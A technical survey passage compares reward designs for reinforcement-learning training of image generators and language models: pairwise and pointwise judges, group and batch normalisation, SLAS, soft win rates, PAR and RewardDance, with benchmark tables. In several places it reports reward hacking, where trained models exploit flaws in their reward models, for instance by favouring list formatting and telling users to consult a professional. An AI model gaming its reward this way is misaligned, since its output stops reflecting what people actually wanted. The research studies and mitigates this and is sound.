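Some developers prefer pointwise rewards. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model trained on absolute scores from 1 to 5 that people gave to single images with one trained on choices between two images, using the Bradley-Terry formula. An image generator trained with the first reward model produced finer textures and fewer artifacts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to absolute scores recording how good an image is, not only which of two is better.

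This result concerns how the reward model is trained, not how it scores images during the generator's training. Both reward models score one image at a time, and win rates could be computed from either model's scores. The evidence is also limited to sample images. The annotators had different instructions too. Those who compared pairs had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, while those who gave scores rated visual quality and realism.

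In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case against pairwise judges. They showed three general vision-language models the same pairs of images in both orders. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its verdict in 25.5% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 44.1% and Qwen3.5-9B in 54.7%. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in half of the pairs. These appear to be pairs of edited images, because the accuracy figures match those the researchers report for edited images, so the rates may differ for images generated from text alone.

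Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a judge that changes its choice when the order is reversed is still right in exactly one of the two orders. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 62.0% of the time overall. Based on the published figures, it was right on about 71% of the pairs for which it made the same choice in both orders.

The inconsistency is a strong reason not to ask a judge only once, but a weaker reason to avoid pairwise judges. On 729 pairs of generated images, Chang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B picked the image people preferred 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. Asking in both orders and combining the answers raised accuracy to 70.1%, from 65.8% for a single question in random order. For a judge from the UnifiedReward family, order mattered much less (68.4% and 61.0%), and combining both orders did not improve accuracy. This may be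 why Swap-Pair added little with Pref-GRPO's own judge.

The other objection to win-rate rewards is the number of requests they need. Bai and colleagues trained several generators with 24 images per prompt. Scoring each image takes 24 requests, while comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 in both orders. Comparing only some of the pairs takes fewer requests, but an image's reward then depends on which images it happens to be compared with.

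One weakness of pointwise scores is that they often tie. When Qwen3.5-9B rated images one at a time, it gave both images the same score in 40.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 56.6% on another. Bai and colleagues reduced these shares to 12.2% and 20.7% with a reward model that first writes a checklist for the prompt and then scores the image against it. They trained this model on human choices between images, but it still scores each image separately. Using it as the reward raised FLUX's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73. They did not train a generator on win rates for comparison, so the result shows that a good pointwise reward can work well, but not that it works better than a pairwise one.

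## When does rescaling the reward change anything?

With group normalisation, multiplying all the scores by 100 changes almost nothing, even when they differ by only thousandths of a point. The size of the reward matters if the program divides by something other than the group's standard deviation, or doesn't divide at all. It also matters if the program applies a nonlinear function to the reward, weighs it against a KL penalty, or adds several rewards together.

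### What group normalisation cancels

Suppose a program replaces every score r in a group with ar + b, where a is positive. Each score's distance from the mean becomes a times as large, and so does the standard deviation σ. With r̄ as the mean of the original scores, the advantage stays the same:

(ar_i + b − (ar̄ + b)) / (aσ) = (r_i − r̄) / σ.

*EmoReward* (2026), a method for training video generators, warns of a consequence of this identity: shifting the rewards can make them look more spread out relative to their mean without improving the advantages. In the earlier example of four HPSv2 scores, the standard deviation is 0.7% of the mean. Subtracting 0.34 from every score raises that ratio to 28%, but the generator gets exactly the same update.

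The scale still has a slight effect through the small constant ε that programs add to the standard deviation. Multiplying the scores by a has the same effect as dividing ε by a. Suppose ε is 0.0001, as in the experiments of *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, and a group of PickScores around 0.23 has a standard deviation of 0.0005. The constant makes the advantages 17% smaller. If the program reports the same scores multiplied by 100, so that they lie around 23, the reduction is only 0.2%.

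Group normalisation can also cancel a scaling that developers want. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve a problem at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving it in one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). They prove that, with a KL penalty, this goal has the same best solution as ordinary training in which each problem's pass-or-fail reward is multiplied by that rate, calculated using the best solution's success rate for p. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 if p is 10% and 0.004 if p is 90%, so the harder problem should count 729 times as much as the easier one.

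All attempts at the same problem share the same multiplier, so group normalisation removes it completely. Matrenok and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the advantages after normalisation. An image-training program that multiplied scores to emphasise difficult prompts would lose the multiplier in the same way and could use the same remedy.

Group normalisation generally doesn't cancel a nonlinear curve applied to the reward, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo only shifts and multiplication by a constant. Matrenok and colleagues showed this with a code-writing model rewarded for the share of tests its programs passed. They converted each reward into a percentile among the original model's outputs, then applied a curve that gave extra credit near the top. The curve had its intended effect even with group normalisation. The model trained with it did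 slightly worse on a single attempt than one trained without it, but better when only the best of many attempts counted.

Pass-or-fail rewards are an exception because they take only two values. Applying any increasing function to them is the same as scaling them by a positive constant and shifting them, and group normalisation cancels both changes.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and graded rewards

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the balance between prompts only if the standard deviation differs from group to group. With pass-or-fail rewards, it cannot differ much. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, it ranges from 0.33, when only one output passes or only one fails, to 0.5, when half pass. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* states that, for groups of eight, the division therefore stays within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. The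 same calculation gives 1.81 for groups of 12 and 2.50 for groups of 24.

Graded rewards have no such tight limit. The paper's language models recommend films, books or music, and one of its rewards is the share of people answering a request who named the recommended title. Suppose one of eight lists contains a title that one of 40 people named, and the other seven lists score zero. After the division, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the title.

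In one run with this averaged reward and group normalisation, training broke down after about 850 steps, when the KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. With another model and extra control over list length, training worked normally, so the 40-fold amplification is a worst case that does not always cause damage.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the choice of divisor mattered little, as the bound suggests. The researchers compared group normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, in ten combinations of model and dataset. Group normalisation gave better recommendations in six and batch normalisation in four. Recall, the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the list, differed by at most 0.54 percentage points in nine combinations and by 1.21 points in the other.

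If the divisor does not depend on the group's own rewards, the update is a linear function of the reward. The paper proves that averaging several people's judgements of each output then makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. The proof does not cover group normalisation, because averaging changes the divisor as well as the rewards.

These results suggest that, for image generators, the choice of divisor matters less with a strict pass-or-fail check than with CLIPScore, HPSv2 or PickScore, because the standard deviations of preference scores can easily differ tenfold between prompts.

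### Removing the division

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, with and without the division, to give answers that were both good and varied. The quality reward was a finely graded score from a reward model trained on human preferences. In some runs, they multiplied this score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others in its group, in either wording or meaning. The table shows each result with the division first, then without it. The first two measures are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the third is the number of clearly different answers to the same question.

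| Training reward | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × variety of wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine results improved without the division. The one decline, 0.9 points, is well within the ArenaHard scores' uncertainty of about ±3.5 points. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reliability of those rewards, which leaves the division no noise to amplify. But the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards is nearly constant, which would produce the same result, so the mathematics experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

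Removing the division changes both the balance between prompts and the overall size of the advantages. Without it, making all rewards ten times larger makes all advantages ten times larger too. This may have little effect on the model's weights, because many training programs use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's change by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A gradient that is always ten times larger therefore leads to almost the same change. AdamW does not make prompts within a batch count equally, so those with a wide spread of scores still count for more.

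### The balance with a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the size of the reward matter even with AdamW, because the reward and the penalty contribute to the same gradient. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues start from the standard solution to this problem:

new probability of an output ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

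Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If one image scores d points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is exp(d/β) times what it was in the reference model. With β = 0.5, a PickScore gap of 0.01 on the smaller scale multiplies this ratio by 1.02. The same gap is 1 point on the larger scale and multiplies the ratio by 7.4. A developer who copies β from a program that uses the other scale could therefore make the penalty 100 times too strong or too weak.

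Group normalisation prevents this mistake, but it makes the penalty uneven across prompts. Dividing the reward by σ shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying β by σ. A prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.001 therefore gets a penalty one tenth as strong, relative to its raw scores, as a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.01. The generator can drift as far from the reference model for a gain of 0.001 on the first prompt as for a gain of 0.01 on the second.

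### One divisor for the whole batch

Batch normalisation of rewards is a compromise between dividing by each group's standard deviation and not dividing at all. It subtracts each group's own mean but divides by a standard deviation taken over many prompts. A factor common to all scores still cancels, so the choice between the two PickScore scales makes no difference. But a group whose scores are ten times as widely spread as another's gets advantages ten times as large.

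Sun and colleagues chose batch normalisation over removing the division to keep training stable. Without any division, large rewards could make the gradients explode, and small ones could make learning inefficient.

If a batch's standard deviation is calculated from raw scores, it includes differences between prompts' average scores, which don't help identify the best image for a prompt. Lin and colleagues found that, for CLIPScore at the start of training, the standard deviation was about 0.01 within a prompt's group and roughly four times as large across the batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives a typical advantage of about 0.25, compared with 1 under group normalisation. Subtracting each group's mean before calculating the batch's standard deviation avoids this shrinkage.

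### Making large gaps count more

Sun and colleagues combine batch normalisation with a nonlinear curve in a method called super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS). Let d be the distance of an image's score from its group's mean. Before normalisation, the shaped advantage is

A = sign(d) × |d|^(1+g),

where sign(d) is +1 for images above the mean and −1 for images below it. Setting g to 0 leaves the distances unchanged, while setting it to 1 squares them and keeps their signs. Larger values of g give more weight to images far from the mean.

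The two made-up groups of CLIPScores from Sun and colleagues show the effect. The table treats them as a complete batch, and the values in its last two columns are divided by a common number that makes the average squared advantage 1. It lists only the images above their group's mean, because those below have the same values with a minus sign.

| Image | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation | Batch normalisation with g = 1 |
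|---|---|---|---|
| Wide group, score 0.390 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Wide group, score 0.380 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Narrow group, score 0.369 | 1.34 | 0.19 | 0.020 |
| Narrow group, score 0.368 | 0.45 | 0.063 | 0.0022 |
| Narrow group's share of the squared advantages | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

The best images in the wide and narrow groups have the same advantage under group normalisation. The wide group's advantage is 10 times as large as the narrow group's under batch normalisation and 100 times as large with g = 1.

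The curve affects the balance between groups only because of the common divisor. If a program squared the distances and then applied group normalisation, the wide group's values and their standard deviation would both be 100 times as large as the narrow group's, so the two groups would again have identical advantages. Only the balance within each group would change, with the best image getting 9 times the advantage of the second-best instead of 3 times.

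Win rates enlarge small gaps within a group, while SLAS shrinks them. In the HPSv2 example, image C is barely above the mean and gets about 1/18 of the best image's advantage from the plain scores. Win rates raise this to one third, and SLAS with g = 1 lowers it to about 1/324.

### The reasoning behind the curve

Sun and colleagues derive the formula from a small change in the probabilities of the images. For one prompt, let p(y) be the current probability of image y and let δ(y) be the change in that probability. The changes have to add up to zero. The derivation has four steps:

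1. The gain in average reward is the sum of r(y) × δ(y) over all images. A penalty proportional to the sum of δ(y)² / p(y) keeps the change small. For small changes, this penalty is approximately the KL divergence from the current model.
2. The best change is then proportional to p(y) × d(y), so an image twice as far above the mean gets twice the relative increase in probability.
3. SLAS divides each term of the penalty by |d(y)|^g. This makes it cheaper to change the probability of images that score far from the mean.
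4. The best change becomes proportional to p(y) × |d(y)|^g × (d(y) − c), where the constant c makes the changes add up to zero. Leaving out c gives the SLAS formula.

Leaving out c makes no difference if the scores are symmetric around the mean, but it does in lopsided groups. In the earlier group with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 4, the distances from the mean are +3, 0, −1 and −2. With g = 1, SLAS turns them into +9, 0, −1 and −4, which add up to +4. With c = 2/3, the exact solution gives +7, 0, −1.7 and −5.3. The practical formula therefore reinforces the winner more strongly, and discourages the losers less, than the exact solution does.

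The derivation also assumes, rather than shows, that large gaps deserve extra weight. This assumption enters in the third step, when the penalty changes. Sun and colleagues justify it by arguing that images with small advantages contribute little and are more prone to reward hacking, while those with large advantages bring larger and safer improvements. They chose a power of |d| for simplicity, and a different penalty would have given a different curve.

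The earlier signal-and-noise example supports this assumption for comparisons between prompts. After allowing for the reward model's errors, a typical score gap in the example's wide group corresponds to a difference in true quality about 30 times as large as a typical gap in the narrow group does. SLAS with g = 1 comes closest to this ratio, giving the wide group's gap 11 times as much weight as the narrow group's. Batch normalisation gives it 3.3 times as much, and group normalisation weights the two gaps equally.

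In the same example, there is no reason to transform the scores nonlinearly within a group. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of an image's quality relative to the mean is proportional to its score's distance from the mean. Squaring the distances therefore exaggerates the top image's lead. Multiplying each group's advantages by an estimate of how reliable its scores are would adjust the balance between prompts without this distortion, but it would require knowing how large the reward model's errors are.

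SLAS also gives outliers more influence. Suppose one image in a group of 12 is badly broken and scores far below the other 11, which all score the same. Its score is 11 times as far from the mean as theirs, and with g = 1 its advantage is 121 times as large in magnitude. An image that scores far too high because of a flaw in the reward model gets the same extra weight. Win rates usually limit the effect of such images.

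Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on g to keep the updates stable, based on the largest possible distance from the mean. They divide by the logarithm of this distance, which is negative when the distance is below 1. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the upper limit becomes a lower one. Raw CLIPScore and HPSv2 gaps are far below 1, so the limit makes sense only if the scores are first normalised in a way that allows distances above 1.

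### How well the shaped advantages worked

Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, which uses group normalisation, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. They used the same public set of prompts and the same reward, a weighted sum of HPS-v2.1 and the CLIP score, for both methods. They tested the trained generators on GenEval and on UniGenBench++, an extended version of UniGenBench with short and long prompts. The table shows the results for FLUX.

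| Test | Original FLUX | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |
| Long prompts, style | 90.37 | 79.24 | 83.55 |
| Long prompts, text in the image | 35.60 | 23.91 | 30.43 |
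| Long prompts, logical reasoning | 47.06 | 49.02 | 53.19 |

SLAS mostly avoided the damage that DanceGRPO caused. Its overall GenEval score was only 0.01 above the original FLUX's, and it was worse at counting. On long prompts, it still scored 0.90 points below the original overall, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a training set dominated by short prompts. Its clearest gain over the original was in logical reasoning, where DanceGRPO also improved.

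During training, SLAS raised HPS-v2.1 faster than DanceGRPO and steadily increased the CLIP score, which barely moved with DanceGRPO. Its better benchmark results therefore did not come from optimising the reward less. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where DanceGRPO caused no overall decline, the difference was small. GenEval rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with DanceGRPO and to 0.53 with SLAS.

The FLUX comparison depends on an unusually weak result for DanceGRPO. With the same two rewards, Xue and colleagues reached 0.687 on GenEval, which is higher than the 0.67 for SLAS. They used their own selection of prompts, which may explain the difference, so the advantage of SLAS could be smaller with better training prompts.

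No experiment separates the effect of the curve from that of batch normalisation. SLAS differs from DanceGRPO in both respects, and the paper does not give the value of g used in the experiments. A run with batch normalisation and g = 0 would show what the curve adds. It would resemble ordinary Flow-GRPO, whose code already divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The improvement over DanceGRPO may therefore come largely from batch normalisation, which other programs already used.

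### Adding several rewards

When a program adds rewards together, each reward's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies within a group. Normalising the total does not change their relative influence. For example, if a judge ranks a group of eight images consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. CLIPScores with a standard deviation of 0.01, added without rescaling, would contribute only about 0.1% of the combined variance.

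Lin and colleagues had a less extreme imbalance when they trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that makes an image in four steps. The reward was the equally weighted sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. All five advantage-based training methods ended with a lower CLIPScore than the generator had before training. The researchers then tried larger CLIPScore weights and a larger group with one of these methods, an adaptation of DiffusionNFT, which trains a generator by contrasting good and bad images. The table shows the CLIPScore after 400 iterations. It was 0.2886 at the start.

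| Weights of CLIPScore : HPSv2 : PickScore | Images per prompt | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 24 | 0.2814 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | 24 | 0.3019 |
| CLIPScore only | 24 | 0.3077 |
| CLIPScore only | 72 | 0.3249 |

Giving CLIPScore more weight reversed its decline, but HPSv2 and PickScore then stopped improving. When CLIPScore was the only reward, the images also got lower aesthetic scores and rendered text less accurately. The larger group nearly doubled the gain in CLIPScore, from 0.0191 to 0.0363, but it also used three times as many images, so the extra data may explain some or all of the improvement.

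Lin and colleagues link the original decline to CLIPScore's small spread within groups. At the start of training, CLIPScore accounted for 30.4% of the three scores' combined variance, compared with 53.6% for PickScore and 16.0% for HPSv2. But HPSv2 improved under equal weights with about half of CLIPScore's share, so agreement between the rewards probably matters too. HPSv2 and PickScore were both trained on human preferences, so they are likely to score many of the same images highly and can together outweigh CLIPScore.

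The 8 : 1 : 1 weights were also a very large adjustment. Variance grows with the square of the weight, so CLIPScore's share of it rose from 30% to about 97%, ignoring correlations between the scores. Weights of roughly 1.3 : 1.8 : 1 would have given the three scores equal shares. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a moderate adjustment could improve all three scores.

Two other methods did raise all three scores with equal weights, and CLIPScore rose to 0.3217 with one and 0.3172 with the other. Both methods calculate how a small change to the image would change each score and use this directly to adjust the generator. This gives the generator more information than an advantage, which reduces the three scores to one number per image. They require the reward to be a smooth function of the image, so they can't use a check of whether the image contains the right words.

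Another possible solution is normalising each reward within its group before adding them. This gives all the rewards a similar influence, but it also magnifies tiny differences in any reward that is nearly constant. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reads document pages, reports that this method did not work for its combination of rewards. The developers instead set the weights by hand and added a safeguard that reduces a reward's weight by up to 70% when the outputs in a group no longer differ on it. One run showed that the balance needs monitoring, because the formatting reward became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps and the model got worse at reading tables. The report also notes that reweighting cannot help when all outputs fail in the same way, because there are no differences to magnify.

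Li and colleagues multiplied the quality reward by the variety reward, which avoids having to match their scales. Doubling either reward doubles every product, so the products keep the same relative sizes. Multiplying gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 55.2%, compared with 53.2% for normalising the two rewards separately and adding them. The two methods had similar results on ArenaHard's creative writing prompts and produced similar numbers of different answers.

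However, if the reward is quality multiplied by variety, the ranking of answers depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Suppose one answer has a quality of 2 and a variety of 0.5, and another has a quality of 1 and a variety of 1, so both products are 1. Adding 3 to both quality scores makes the products 2.5 and 4, and the second answer ranks higher. Subtracting 3 instead makes them −0.5 and −2, and the first ranks higher. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so developers who multiply them by another reward have to choose one.

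## What if the reward is the probability of beating a reference image?

An image's reward can be the predicted probability that it beats a reference image made for the same prompt. This soft win rate lies between 0 and 1, so a narrow win might earn 0.55 and a clear one 0.95, whereas a plain vote gives both a 1. Language-model developers introduced such rewards to keep training from pushing scores ever higher, not to raise reward variance. Soft win rates widen the spread of rewards for one prompt if the scores are suitably rescaled, but group normalisation cancels nearly all of that increase. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained image and video generators with this kind of reward and took high reward variance as proof that the generators resisted reward hacking, but they measured a different variance from the one that matters in GRPO.

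### From a score gap to a probability

With a pointwise reward model, the program scores both images and applies the Bradley-Terry formula:

soft win rate = sigmoid(r(x) − r(reference)).

With a pairwise judge, the program asks whether the new image is better than the reference and uses the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" as the reward. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a preference depends only on the separate quality of each image. A pairwise judge doesn't need that assumption, but it can't score an image without a reference.

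The sigmoid is steepest where the two images are equally good, and it flattens on both sides.

| Lead over the reference | Soft win rate | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |

An extra point raises the reward about 55 times as much when an image is tied with the reference as when it already leads by five points. Increasing a very high score further therefore adds little reward.

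Group normalisation undoes part of this. Suppose four images lead the reference by 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. Their soft win rates all lie between 0.953 and 0.998, but dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches them to advantages of −1.64, +0.04, +0.68 and +0.92. The plain scores would give −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The sigmoid reduces the credit for the best image and increases the penalty for the worst, but the group has as much weight in the update as it would with plain scores.

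### Small gaps need a temperature

The scores in the table above are on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the sigmoid of the gap between two images' scores is the probability that the first beats the second. HPSv2 reports scores about 100 times smaller, so its gaps have to be divided by a constant, called a temperature, before they go into the sigmoid. The next table shows the win probability for a raw gap of 0.007 at different temperatures.

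| Temperature | Gap after division | Soft win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rescaling) | 0.007 | 0.502 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.517 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 0.999 |

Without rescaling, an HPSv2 score difference of 0.007 gives a win probability of practically 50%, even though that is close to the average difference between two versions of Stable Diffusion. *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment* (2024) lists average scores, multiplied by 100, of 26.95 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 27.73 for SDXL, a later and larger version. A temperature of 0.01 matches the constant in HPSv2's training formula. At 0.001, almost every comparison gives a reward near 0 or 1. CLIPScore was not trained on preferences and has no such constant, so developers would have to fit a temperature to human choices.

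When two images have close scores, a win probability near one half is often correct. Wu and colleagues, who built HPSv2, found that annotators agreed with one another less when two images came from generators with similar HPSv2 scores. Agreement was 92.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against GLIDE, which differ greatly in quality, but only 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0.

Suppose the reference image scores 0.3494, about the mean of the earlier group of four HPSv2 scores. Without a temperature, the sigmoid shrinks the group's standard deviation from 0.0026 to 0.0006. With a temperature of 0.01, it increases the standard deviation to 0.064. After group normalisation, both versions give the same advantages as the raw scores to two decimal places, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line over such a short range. Images C and D, whose raw scores nearly tie, get 0.505 and 0.500 with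 the temperature of 0.01, whereas win rates within the group gave them 2/3 and 1/3.

### An average reward that can rise

If the generator produced the reference image before training, the average soft win rate starts at one half and can then rise, unlike the average win rate within a group.

In *OneReward*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's image generator, to fill in, extend and clean up pictures. Their judge was a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on human choices. The reward was the probability that it answered "yes" when asked whether the new picture was better than one from the original generator. The average reward rose for every task and every criterion, but exploiting the judge would also raise it. In GRPO, a higher average would not change the update.

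A fixed reference can become too easy to beat, which Gong and colleagues warn may hinder learning and lead to reward hacking. In the basic version of their method, the generator gets no further credit once the probability passes a set ceiling. They also tried a reference that improves during training, made by a slowly updated average of the generator's weights. Sample images from this version looked competitive, but the average reward may not rise as the images get better, because the reference improves too.

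Comparing every image in a group with one shared reference saves comparisons. It also limits the harm from a judge's bias toward one position, because the new image can always take the same position. A constant bonus for that position then has the same effect as a slightly weaker reference and doesn't change the order of the images. However, the reference must be the same for the whole group, or an image could get a higher reward just because its reference was weaker.

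### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from a weakness of raw Bradley-Terry scores. An extra point always counts the same, however good the answer already is. They derived an alternative in four steps:

1. Call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. Its probability of being good is sigmoid(r − r_ref).
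2. Aim for a model that gives each answer its original probability times this probability raised to the power 1/β, where β sets how far the model may move.
3. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β leads to the original probability times exp(u/β).
4. The two results match if u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller shift is safer because a learned reward model is unlikely to tell two such answers apart reliably.

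The log-sigmoid and plain sigmoid curves are similar above the reference but differ below it. An answer that improves from three points below the reference to two points below gains 0.92 with the log-sigmoid but only 0.07 with the plain sigmoid. The log-sigmoid therefore concentrates training on poor answers.

The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and, separately, harmless. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the original model's answers to the same prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the original model, as judged by a larger language model and by a larger reward model that played no part in training. The models trained with it were also less reliant on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, which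 the reward models scored highly.

Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because it shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without a prompt-specific reference made results worse.

The logarithm also helps when rewards are added together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed rewards add up to a higher total for the first answer. If the two judgements are independent, that answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both, compared with 45% for the second.

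### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm and used the plain sigmoid. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages the soft win rate over several reference answers from the original model. They designed the reward to have an upper limit and to grow quickly at first, then level off. At the start of training, the model is evenly matched with its references, where the sigmoid is steepest.

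The main argument for limiting the reward concerns the critic, the extra network PPO uses to predict the reward. Very large rewards are harder to predict, and the critic's errors distort the advantages. Fu and colleagues prove that if the reward at every word is below 1 in size, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. But they set γ to 1 in their experiments, which makes this bound infinite. A simpler bound still applies to a soft win rate given once at the end, which lies between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of at most 0.25.

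They also prove that the sigmoid is the least noisy reward among all those with the same average. If an answer has a 70% chance of winning, always giving it a reward of 0.7 is less noisy than giving it 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses. This is a good reason to prefer win probabilities to single win-or-lose votes, but the proof does not compare the sigmoid with raw scores, which have a different average. In both proofs the benefit is lower variance, whereas Pref-GRPO was meant to raise a different variance, the one among the rewards within a group.

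The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model. The table shows the win rate against the model before reinforcement learning, corrected for answer length. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers to AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general questions.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Scaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
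| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

A separate test set determined the best checkpoint, so PAR's best checkpoint can score below its final one. PAR prevented the complete collapse that occurred when training on raw scores, but before that collapse, the raw scores had produced an equally good model. PAR therefore gives developers more time to stop training but doesn't raise the best quality they can reach. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect reward hacking to occur if training goes on long enough.

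PAR worked as well with one reference answer as with ten, but much worse with none. The researchers also compared the reward model's predicted win rates with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two agreed up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, beyond which the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 fell. A predicted win rate of 80% requires a reward lead of only 1.4 points over the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so the sigmoid slows the generator near that threshold but doesn't stop it from going past.

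The effect was much smaller with GRPO. With five answers per group, PAR did slightly better than raw scores late in training, and neither led to reward hacking. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic. Image generators do exploit their rewards under GRPO, however, so lacking a critic doesn't always prevent reward hacking. Still, because GRPO has no critic, PAR's large gains with PPO are weak evidence of what a soft win rate would add to GRPO for images.

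### How RewardDance trains a generator

RewardDance uses a judge's "yes" probability, as OneReward does, but chooses its references more carefully. It trains the generator with reward feedback learning (ReFL), which needs neither groups nor advantages:

1. The original generator makes N images for a prompt. The reward model compares them in pairs, and the images with the most wins become references.
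2. The generator in training removes part of the noise from a new image and then predicts the finished picture in a single jump.
3. The reward model compares this picture with a reference. The reward is the probability of "yes".
4. The program calculates how small changes to the picture would raise that probability, and passes this information back through the reward model to adjust the generator's weights.

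Here the sigmoid's flattening shrinks the gradient, and no group normalisation scales it back up. If P is the probability of "yes", the gradient of the reward is P(1 − P) times the gradient of the judge's log-odds. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99.

The judge also gets a list of criteria, such as whether the objects, written text and style match the prompt. A stronger model wrote explanations for the judge's training data. The judge learned to answer before explaining, so the program can read the probability of "yes" without waiting for the explanation.

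### Larger reward models, better images

In RewardDance, "reward scaling" means enlarging the reward model, from one billion to 26 billion parameters, not changing the numerical size or curve of the reward. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human choices in outside datasets and how well the trained generators followed their prompts. People scored prompt-following out of 100 by checking whether the images contained the key elements of 240 prompts.

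| Parameters of the reward model | Accuracy on outside data | FLUX | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Increasing the reward model's size produced a large gain for Seedream 3.0. For FLUX, the smallest reward model already produced more than half of the improvement. Video generators also benefited from larger reward models. In text-to-video comparisons against the generator before reinforcement learning, the win rate minus the loss rate rose from 28% with the smallest reward model to 49% with the largest. These are all single results without error bars, but the same trend appears across several generators, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

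The effect of the reference image itself was smaller. The next comparison uses reward models with eight billion parameters.

| Reward | FLUX | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Ordinary score for one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes" for one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes" against a reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

An ordinary pointwise score achieved 63% of the total gain on FLUX and 88% on Seedream 3.0. Adding the reference image contributed 1.4 points on FLUX and 0.6 on Seedream 3.0. Training the judge on written explanations helped more, raising Seedream 3.0's score from 81.6 to 83.6.

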